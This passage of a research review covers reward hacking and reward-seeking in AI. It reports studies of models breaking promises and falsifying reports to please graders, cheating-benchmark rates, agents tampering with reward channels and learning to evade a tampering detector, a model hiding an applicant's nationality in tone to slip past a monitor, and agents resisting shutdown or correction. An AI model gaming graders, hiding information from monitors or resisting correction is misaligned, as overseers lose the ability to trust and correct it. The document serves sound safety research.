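The late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were about 68 times higher under the first belief than under the second, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

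The late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so teaching it that lying is rewarded had little effect. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though those documents also described a leadership that wanted the task done. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' repeated discussion of honesty had this general effect, which appeared in the late checkpoint only when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty.

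The written reasoning sometimes made the motive explicit. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it.

### Does practice at cheating make a model seek reward?

Neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering how its reward is determined. A reward-seeker may also do honest work consistently if its grader is well designed.

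Reward hacking in small simulated worlds also requires no interest in a grader. The AI Safety Gridworlds, published by Jan Leike and colleagues in 2017, are simple grids that expose unsafe behaviour in learning agents. Language models trained in them tend to start out competent, find a strategy that earns reward, and settle on it before they discover the safe one. This happened in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and changing the prompts or encouraging more exploration did not prevent it. Like Metoyer's agents with the reset button, the models got stuck because they failed to find an alternative, and nothing suggests that they thought about where the reward came from.

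To see whether the two are linked in practice, Højmark and colleagues tested two models from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood had rewarded them for passing tests on programming tasks, without checking how they passed, and both had learned to interfere with the tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists changed as follows:

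| Model | Before training to reward-hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply, which fits its larger rise. But the larger rise may also reflect that the documents described an OpenAI grader and gpt-oss-120b is an OpenAI model. Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot, may have been less likely to treat that grader as its own.

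The figures of 33 and 86 are for one matter of style on one set of tasks. The other two matters of style showed the same trend on those tasks, and the gaps were generally larger after hacking practice on the other tasks too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task, where the estimates were very uncertain.

### What the measurement cannot separate

The method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake (a terminal motive) from one that wants it only as a means to something else (an instrumental motive), like the plant-watering robot. Both follow the grader when its preferences change, so both produce the same gap. Developers probably most need to know about the second kind, because it has no reason to behave well once approval no longer serves its goal.

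The gap is also relative. It shows whether the grader has more influence than users or the leadership, but a source the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could have more influence than any of them. A gap of zero is hard to interpret because the team had to revise its documents and training many times before the method worked. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to graders, or the training on the documents might not have worked.

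The conclusions are about the original model, but fine-tuning produces a slightly different one. The researchers assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the models on a broad range of unrelated tasks. Future models may detect that someone has edited their beliefs. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming problems.

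Still, the results change the debate over whether training makes an agent want reward. Turner argues from the observation that a policy can earn reward without representing it, but the late o3 checkpoint clearly represented its grader and acted on its beliefs about the grader. It still falls short of Turner's reward optimiser, which would try to influence the signal itself, because a model that breaks a promise in order to pass the tests does not alter the tests. Hacker-Opus comes closer because it altered its own reward function in simulation, but Anthropic had chosen its training tasks because they were flawed.

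### How often do current models cheat?

Several organisations now publish rates of visible cheating, and the numbers vary widely. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on December 1 with a benchmark for reward hacking. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates in its announcement, between 0.7% and 9.5%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of tests.

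The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench produced much higher cheating rates in September, ranging from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, depending on the model.

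Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts and how it creates the opportunity:

| | CheatBench | Gray Swan | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A ready-made answer planted in every task | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each variant run five times | Cybersecurity tests with a stated scope |
| What counts | Using the planted answer, although no rule forbids it | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | Leaving the scope or breaking an explicit rule |

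Every CheatBench task gives the model a chance to cheat, and the model has to work out for itself that using the answer defeats the purpose. Some of the cheating it records may therefore come from models misunderstanding what is allowed. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour. But misunderstanding can't explain every case. One Claude Opus model failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file in its next action.

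Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers harm that has little to do with copying. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent counted as cheating if it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model could avoid misusing answer keys and still be careless with other people's files, or the reverse.

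A model's average cheating rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Infobae reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 52.5%. With nine game tasks for every knowledge-work task, the same model would average 14.5%.

Even CheatBench's own figures are hard to compare over time. 24tv.ua's *Як штучний інтелект вчиться ошукувати систему* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 among the models in the September test, where no model scored below 48.2%. By October, IT Brew was reporting 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. The score for Muse Spark 1.3 apparently fell by at least 9 points in a month with no change of version, so the tasks, the scoring or the software around the model had probably changed. The lower October figures may therefore not reflect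 better models.

Grok and Gemini models do badly on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test, and Claude Opus 5.5 does well on both. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and found that they cheated more after reinforcement learning. Closing off the shortcuts reduced the cheating.

A rate of 0.8% is much better than 62.8%, but Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to zero because working agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with a 0.8% probability of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% probability of cheating at least once. At a rate of 4.1%, that probability is over 98%.

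### Honest because someone is checking

A low rate of cheating would be good for users even if the model's motive were wrong, but it is weak evidence of that motive, because a reward-seeker that believes honesty earns the reward will be honest. The late o3 checkpoint broke only 9% of its promises when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A tester who saw only this figure might have ranked it among the more trustworthy models.

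Benchmarks are also among the settings where a model is most likely to suspect that it is being graded for honesty. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. It may have done so out of loyalty to the user, or because it guessed that this choice would score well with the real grader. Such guesses should become easier as developers train models against known forms of cheating, so scores could improve without any change in what the models pursue.

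AISI uses another language model to look for cheating in the records of its tests. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds. Asking the tested models doesn't reliably reveal the missed cases, because they rarely admit to cheating. Mazeika warns that training can teach models to avoid their monitors if that is the most efficient way to get the reward.

High rates of using planted answers are also a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model may use a planted answer because it treats the file as permitted material, or out of a habit unrelated to the grader. To find out how far a model's honesty depends on reward, testers could run the same benchmark on two copies with opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. A rate of 0.8% in both copies would be much stronger evidence of honesty than 0.8% in one.

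## Can an agent be built to value the cause instead of the signal?

A reward-seeking model is honest only to the extent that its grader rewards honesty. One alternative is to design an agent that compares plans without predicting its reward. Most work on such designs concerns idealised agents that plan with a model of the world, and the main proposals predate the experiments on language models by several years.

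The cleaning robot can rewrite its counting program to give +1,000 for any picture. If it is an ordinary reward maximiser, it predicts that it will receive 1,000 after the rewrite. If it instead predicts the state of the office after the rewrite and applies its present counting rule to that prediction, the rewrite gains nothing, because the office will still contain three messes and the plan will score −3 on every step. Several designs score imagined futures this way, by what the agent believes and values now.

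In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a reward maximiser would enter the machine, whereas an agent that values states of the world would stay out.

### Putting the utility function inside the planner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents with a utility function in place of a reward. The function, U, gives a number to every possible history of actions and observations. An observation-utility agent picks the action *a* with the highest

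Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

where *h* is a possible history and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*. The robot can imagine a history in which it rewrites U, but it scores that history with the U it has now.

Designers seldom know the right U, so Dewey also described an agent that learns it:

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

The inner sum runs over candidate utility functions, and P(U | h) is the probability of each one after history *h*. The designers must supply P(U | h), the learning rule, in advance. The agent can revise its opinion of U, but it judges every revision by the rule it started with.

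The blog post *value learners and wireheading* uses a sandwich-delivery drone to show why an agent should judge each future by what it will have learned by then. The customer is either at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores every future by its present 50-50 opinion, going to either destination is worth 0.5, and checking first lowers that to 0.4. If it instead uses the opinion it would hold after checking, checking first is worth 0.9. So an agent that is still learning what people want can't score futures only by its current guess.

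Looking ahead brings back some of the old danger, however, because the agent may prefer futures in which it learns that its goal is easy. U also depends only on actions and observations, so the robot could score well by hanging a photograph of a clean office in front of its camera. The designers could give a low score to any history in which it does this, but they would have to think of every such trick.

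### Utility over what the agent believes

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, addressed the photograph problem by defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of its environment. In simplified form,

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, M) × u(z)

Here M is the model, *z* is a possible course of events in the outside world, and *u* measures how good those events are. If the robot caps its lens with three messes on the floor, its model still includes all three. Capping the lens is worth −30, the same as doing nothing, while cleaning is worth about −7.8.

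Hibbard stresses that the utility function must account for both the agent's actions and its observations, since the agent learns its model from both. A robot that remembers putting on the cap can explain the black picture. The definition also requires assumptions about the environment, and the designers must be able to find the things they care about in the model the agent has built. Hibbard had earlier proposed that a superintelligent machine should first learn to recognise people and their emotions.

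Hibbard illustrates the approach with two simple examples. If the delusion box is the right way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without a reward signal, he thinks model-based utility is a way to avoid wireheading.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of rewards, since giving a reward is much easier than writing a utility function over a neural network's internal states. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about a true utility function that it can't see. The value of an action is

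V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

with the sum taken over states *s*, rewards *r* and utility functions *u*. B holds the agent's predictions about which state will follow and which reward it will observe there. C holds its beliefs about the utility function, updated on the reward.

This formula alone changes nothing. If the agent takes every reward at face value, the utility functions that survive the update all give state *s* a utility of exactly *r*, so V(a) is just the expected reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess agent that is unsure whether its designers want it to win or lose:

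| Candidate utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good (false) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose the game and rig its sensor to read 1. Only the second function gives a lost position a utility of 1, so after the update the agent is certain that losing is good. The plan is therefore worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0. The agent has manipulated its evidence to support the goal that is easier to satisfy.

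Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions that meet a constraint. In every state *s* that the action might lead to, and for every reward *r*,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The left side is the probability the agent assigns to observing the reward. The right side is the probability the reward should have, given the agent's beliefs about what is valuable. For the rigged loss, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to choose it. An honest loss is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

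Under the constraint, the expected change in the agent's beliefs about utility is zero, and the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives may surprise it, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs about what is valuable in a particular direction. The constraint is closely related to a principle Armstrong proposed in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

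The theorem removes the incentive to tamper, but tampering can still happen by accident. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position because both functions predict a reward of 0 there. In Everitt and Hutter's example, it also passes in the lost position, but under their definition it fails there.

They also tested the design in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor read the maximum of 3. The constrained agent chose only among permitted states, and under most settings all of these had an accurate sensor.

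The constraint works only if the agent's two sets of beliefs agree wherever nobody has tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B in a few situations that the designers know to be free of tampering. Two well-chosen situations were enough in the toy world, which had ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards. No one has a comparable list of candidates for a concept like human happiness. The theory also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem.

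### Tracing incentives through a diagram

These proposals use different formulas, which makes it hard to see which kinds of tampering each one prevents. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter and two co-authors analysed them in a common framework, causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision.

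An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it is able to, and if doing so would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows that runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the thing in question, to a reward. For the cleaning robot there are at least two such paths:

- action → state of the office → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The designers want the robot to use only the first path. If they can redesign the agent to remove the second path, it has no reason to tamper with the reward function, however capable it becomes. A path that remains shows only that an incentive is possible, so Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to rule out incentives, not to prove that they exist.

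### Rocks and diamonds

The running example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the reward function correctly gives +1 per step for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. The agent can also step on a tile that flips the reward for rocks to +1.

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, each computed by whatever reward function is in place at the time. It can get 1 per step by bringing only the diamond, or 3 by flipping the tile and bringing everything.

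An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation applies its present function to every future state:

R(S₁; Θ_now) + R(S₂; Θ_now) + R(S₃; Θ_now) + …

S is the state at each step, and Θ_now is the reward function's current settings. By this measure, a goal area with one diamond and two rocks is worth 1 − 2, or −1. Flipping the tile before bringing only the diamond gains nothing and delays the diamond. Everitt and colleagues trace the method to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a theoretical agent that could rewrite any part of its own code.

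The result depends on three assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also reward states of the world, not its own future settings. Finally, if the agent plans around changes to its function, those settings must not reveal anything about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function just to see how the user reacts.

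### When the present function is wrong

In the published version of the example, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. It will receive the correct function if it passes a user standing on the grid. The standard agent avoids the user, sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1, and collects everything.

The behavior of a current-reward-function agent depends on how it treats its future self. Suppose it foresees that after meeting the user it will gather diamonds. Its present reward function gives that outcome a low score, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, a conflict between the agent's later choices and its earlier plans. The agent never tampers with its reward function, but by avoiding the user it preserves the designers'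 mistake.

The other variant, the "TI-ignoring" agent, plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. It walks past the user on its way to the rocks, receives the correction and gathers diamonds instead. If the user stood well off that route, the agent would presumably gather rocks.

An agent that resists correction may also resist being switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a simple proof that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever it values continuing above the zero reward it would get after shutdown. Valuing the cause can make this worse. Suppose a cleaning robot sees three messes. If it cares about its signal, it expects −7.8 from working and 0 from being switched off, so it would welcome shutdown. If it cares about the office, it compares −7.8 with the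 −30 it assigns to an office left dirty, so it has a reason to resist.

Everitt and colleagues also consider two designs that allow for correction. A direct-learning agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intends, and treats the user's actions as evidence of what that function is. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Neither agent can choose which function it ends up with.

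| Design | In the example | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists legitimate updates; must predict how changed versions of itself would act |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | Doesn't protect its function from accidents or prepare for changes |
| Direct learning | Goes to a trusted user at once, then gathers diamonds | Designers must specify how user behaviour relates to what users want; a mistake here can make it ignore valid updates |
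| Counterfactual | Works out what the user would have said and gathers diamonds | Must predict events that never happen; may ignore an update that the safe policy would not have led to |

The last two designs can also require a lot of computation, and both give the agent a reason to gather information about what the user wants. Gathering this information is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could include forcibly interrogating the user. They suggest combining one of these two ways of learning with a design that ignores the possibility that people will change the agent's learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace that process without the agent resisting.

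A developer may get one of the first two variants without choosing it. Existing analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns values from the actions the agent actually takes next, tend to resist changes. Q-learning, which learns values as if the best-valued action will follow, tends to ignore changes.

### Pictures taped to the lens

Current-reward-function optimisation protects the reward function but not its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of them. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens. An agent can cover all four squares with fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and receive the highest possible reward from its current reward function, which counts the diamonds in the agent's view, including fakes.

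The fakes also block the agent's own view, unless its reward function has a separate camera.

In theory, a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can solve the problem. On this grid, it could reward the agent only for going one step up, walking to the right and stopping. But a designer who knew the right moves in advance could program them directly.

The more practical remedy implements Hibbard's idea as a belief-based reward, which is computed from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. It works on the grid because the agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fakes. The agent can also clear the fakes later, so it predicts its future observations better if it keeps track of where the diamond really is. If no observation ever revealed the truth, the agent would have no reason to include it in its beliefs.

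The reward function must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs as the agent learns. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour. The two variants respond to this problem differently. An agent that considers such changes may try to stop its own world model from improving, unless someone updates the reward function to match. An agent that ignores them will let the model change but won't make sure the reward function is updated too. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only if the reward function can correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

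### A version that learns

For years these designs existed mostly as theory. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* turned the principle into a filter for standard deep reinforcement learning. In it, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski give the agent a learned model of its reward and have it check any experience whose reward differs from the model's prediction. The agent copies itself twice, trains one copy with the new experience and one without, and scores both policies by its current estimates. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

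Their version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that makes each rock appear to give a reward of +10. An agent that has already learned that rocks give −1 and diamonds give +1 can foresee that learning from the new experience would make it collect rocks, which it rates badly by its current estimates. In four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward signal.

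The filter had to look far enough ahead. It didn't reliably prevent hacking when the researchers compared policies before and after a single training step, because one step hardly changes behaviour. By the time behaviour does change, the agent's estimates already favour the hack.

The filter's contribution is less clear. When the researchers removed it and trained agents on a frozen copy of the early reward model, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Most of the protection in those tasks seems to have come from learning about reward before any hacking was possible. The filter mattered where the early model contained errors.

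The method needs a starting set of experiences without hacking, and without that set it did no better than the ordinary learner. In the grid worlds, these experiences came from a version with the loophole removed. In one of those worlds, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the filter worked only because the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. Training on the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. If the early reward model already gives high reward to the wrong thing, as it might for the boat in CoastRunners, the filter will preserve that error.

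### Where does the utility function come from?

All of these agents need a function that defines which states of the world are good. The blog post *Universal agents and utility functions* compares a reward maximiser to someone trying to raise bars on a screen without knowing what they measure. It argues that a utility function could tie the bars to patterns in the world, but that describing those patterns is strictly harder than specifying rewards. For example, a designer can press a button to reward the agent when an office looks clean without being able to define a clean office.

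In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is that an agent that predicts its reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies it. Observation-utility agents solve this by using the utility function to judge plans instead of predicting its output. The hard problem arises when nobody can write the function down. If it has to measure, say, how much a person likes a plan, the agent may be able to manipulate the person. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the easy problem is reward-function tampering and the hard one is feedback tampering, while input tampering doesn't fit neatly into either.

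Demski illustrates the difficulty with a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If it learns to classify camera images, it can get a positive classification by showing the camera a video of a bridge being built. The designers could add negative examples of this trick, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps getting smarter.

If the classifier instead reads the system's model of the world, as Hibbard would recommend, the system might reject a new kind of video for the right reason, that no bridge is there. But the concept "whatever people labelled as a bridge when they made these particular examples" fits the training data at least as well. Negative examples can't separate the two concepts, since nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. Cohen's agent faced the same ambiguity between message and meaning with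 its camera, and data from the same channel can't resolve it.

Value reinforcement learning has the same weakness. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that calls a state good whenever the observed reward is high. This function is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor has been tampered with, so no evidence can count against it. An agent that came to believe in it would tamper with its sensor even while valuing states of the world as designed. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too low a probability to matter, but Cohen considers it unsafe to rely on this with a capable agent.

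One approach is to allow only candidate functions that ignore the condition of the reward sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then gains nothing directly by corrupting the sensor. This requires separating the sensor from the rest of the world inside the agent's model, which is hard if the model is a neural network.

Demski suggests having people evaluate the system's concepts as well as its results. They might classify imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world with no people to label it, which the intended concept would count as a bridge but one based on human labels would not. But the system would need to explain its concepts in terms people can understand, and Demski calls that a Pandora's box of its own. Other proposals change how people give feedback during training.

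### Does the hard problem assume too much?

Anyone who accepts Turner's view of reward can reply that both of Demski's problems start from a mistake. On that view, designers need only a sequence of rewards that gives the agent good values, not a formula that an optimiser can't exploit. The timing of rewards might matter more than exactly what they measure, because an agent that valued diamonds before it learned about its training could keep that value, like Byrnes's child with the sweets.

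The counterargument is that reward can't correct this error. A model that correctly represents what produces its rewards will predict them at least as well as one that represents diamonds, so training never favours diamonds over the process that produces the rewards. The order of training may not help much either if a large network contains something like both concepts from the start.

Turner's view is more convincing for an agent that learns about the world gradually than for a language model that has already read about reward. Applying it also requires designers to know which values a sequence of rewards has produced.

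### When the world model changes

Even a correct utility function can stop making sense when an agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states of one model, and which then discovers a more accurate one. If the new model has no states that correspond exactly to the old ones, the agent has to translate its goal. The paper proposes a method for this, but describes it as ad hoc and suitable only for a certain class of models.

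The cleaning robot could run into this quite soon. Suppose its first model counts the messes in a room, each worth −1, and it later learns a better model that represents dust, grease and bacteria but not messes. It then has to decide how much grease equals one mess, and whether bacteria count at all. The robot might refuse the better model if it considers how such changes would affect its goal. Otherwise, it might adopt the model and pursue a slightly different goal from then on.

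*Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests that the system could keep its original labelled examples and relearn the concept from them whenever its model changes. The robot would look for whatever combination of dust, grease and bacteria best separates the rooms people called clean from those they called dirty. This gives the concept a stable basis, but it also preserves the labellers' limits. If they worked from photographs, they would have labelled a kitchen counter wiped with a filthy cloth as clean, and a robot that knew about bacteria would learn to leave the bacteria on the counter.

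## Can training keep the signal tied to its cause?

A caretaker who can't define a clean office can usually still say that it's better for a cleaning robot to mop up a mess than to cover it with a sheet. Several training methods rely on such judgements instead of a utility function. But the judgements have to reach the robot through some channel, and a capable robot may be able to interfere with them there.

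### Doing one action and asking about another

Ordinary training credits an action with whatever feedback follows it. If the action corrupts the feedback, it gets the credit for the corruption too. The supervisor could avoid this by scoring each action before the robot carries it out, but then the robot would have to wait for an answer at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a method that has a similar effect without the waiting:

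1. The robot draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It carries out one of them, *a*, and only asks about the other, *k*.
2. The supervisor scores *k*, taking its long-term consequences into account.
3. The score travels to the robot through a channel that *a* may have corrupted.
4. Training uses the score that arrives to make *k* more or less likely. It gives *a* no credit.

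The update is the REINFORCE formula with *k* in place of the action the robot took:

Δθ = α × (approval of k + corruption from a) × ∇ log π(k | s)

The supervisor's score already accounts for later consequences, so the robot needs to maximise only the next score, which amounts to a discount rate of 0.

Suppose the robot mops half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor gives mopping a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next:

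| The robot does | The robot asks about | Score that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping | Mopping | 1 |
| Mopping | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Mopping | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

An ordinary learner always gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so only the first and last rows occur. It therefore assigns tampering a value of 10 and mopping a value of 1. For the decoupled learner, all four rows occur equally often. Its average score is 6 for queries about mopping and 5 for queries about tampering, so mopping correctly leads by 1. If the robot tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, and the lead is still 1. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption.

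This is true only on average. When the robot happens to tamper and ask about tampering in the same step, training still credits tampering with 10. Other steps cancel out that credit over time, but the learning is noisier.

The proof assumes that the corruption doesn't depend on which action the robot asked about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For instance, a robot might persuade the caretaker that tampering is good, which would raise the score for tampering but not the score for mopping. If the robot gets the extra 10 only when it both tampers and asks about tampering, mopping averages 1 and tampering averages 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the robot tampers. Training then favours mopping if the robot tampers less than 10% of the time and favours tampering if it does so more often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee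 could hold while such actions are rare, but they haven't proved one.

Decoupling therefore removes the incentive to inflate feedback on all actions alike, but not the incentive to win approval for a particular action. It also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge actions the agent never takes and know the environment well enough to predict their consequences.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

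*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulated 3D world where the team tested the method. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, two blocks on the floor store the feedback as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can change the next reading by pushing one block, or every reading from then on by pushing the other.

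In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The approval scores came from a network trained on the task with secure rewards, which had learned nothing about tampering and so never penalised it. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

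| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward, stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
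| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure channel gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent also moved them 6% of the time.

However, most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from long-term reward to immediate approval, which cut the rate from 78% to 18% or 26%. Decoupling accounted for the rest of the reduction. The agent that maximised only its next approval score didn't go looking for the blocks. It gathered apples until its route brought it close to a block, threw the block to get a high reading, and went back to the apples. If there is no chance to tamper near the best route, immediate approval may be enough without decoupling.

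The detector became less reliable when it was used in training, a problem that matters for other remedies too. When Uesato and colleagues tried it on a finished agent, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired, and that agent learned to move each block a little at a time, tampering undetected in 46% of episodes. The penalty for pressing the reset button in Metoyer's experiments didn't have this weakness, because the program recorded every press.

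These are averages over two training runs per agent, and most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. No human supervisor could score that many actions, so a practical version would have to learn from far less feedback.

### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the other half of this result. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

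reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

and nothing that comes later. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, who approves of steps that seem useful for the rest of the task.

MONA is meant to prevent hacks that take several steps, none of which would earn reward without the others. Suppose the cleaning robot has to fetch a lens cap from a cupboard before it can cover its camera. Ordinary training reinforces the trip to the cupboard because it leads to later reward. Under MONA, the trip earns reward only if the overseer sees a reason for it. An overseer who sees nothing useful in the trip can withhold approval without recognising it as part of a hack.

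Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on good-quality hidden tests.

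In the second setting, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low compared with her income, but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little money left over. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not change its decisions.

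The monitor does not fully explain this behavior. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began.

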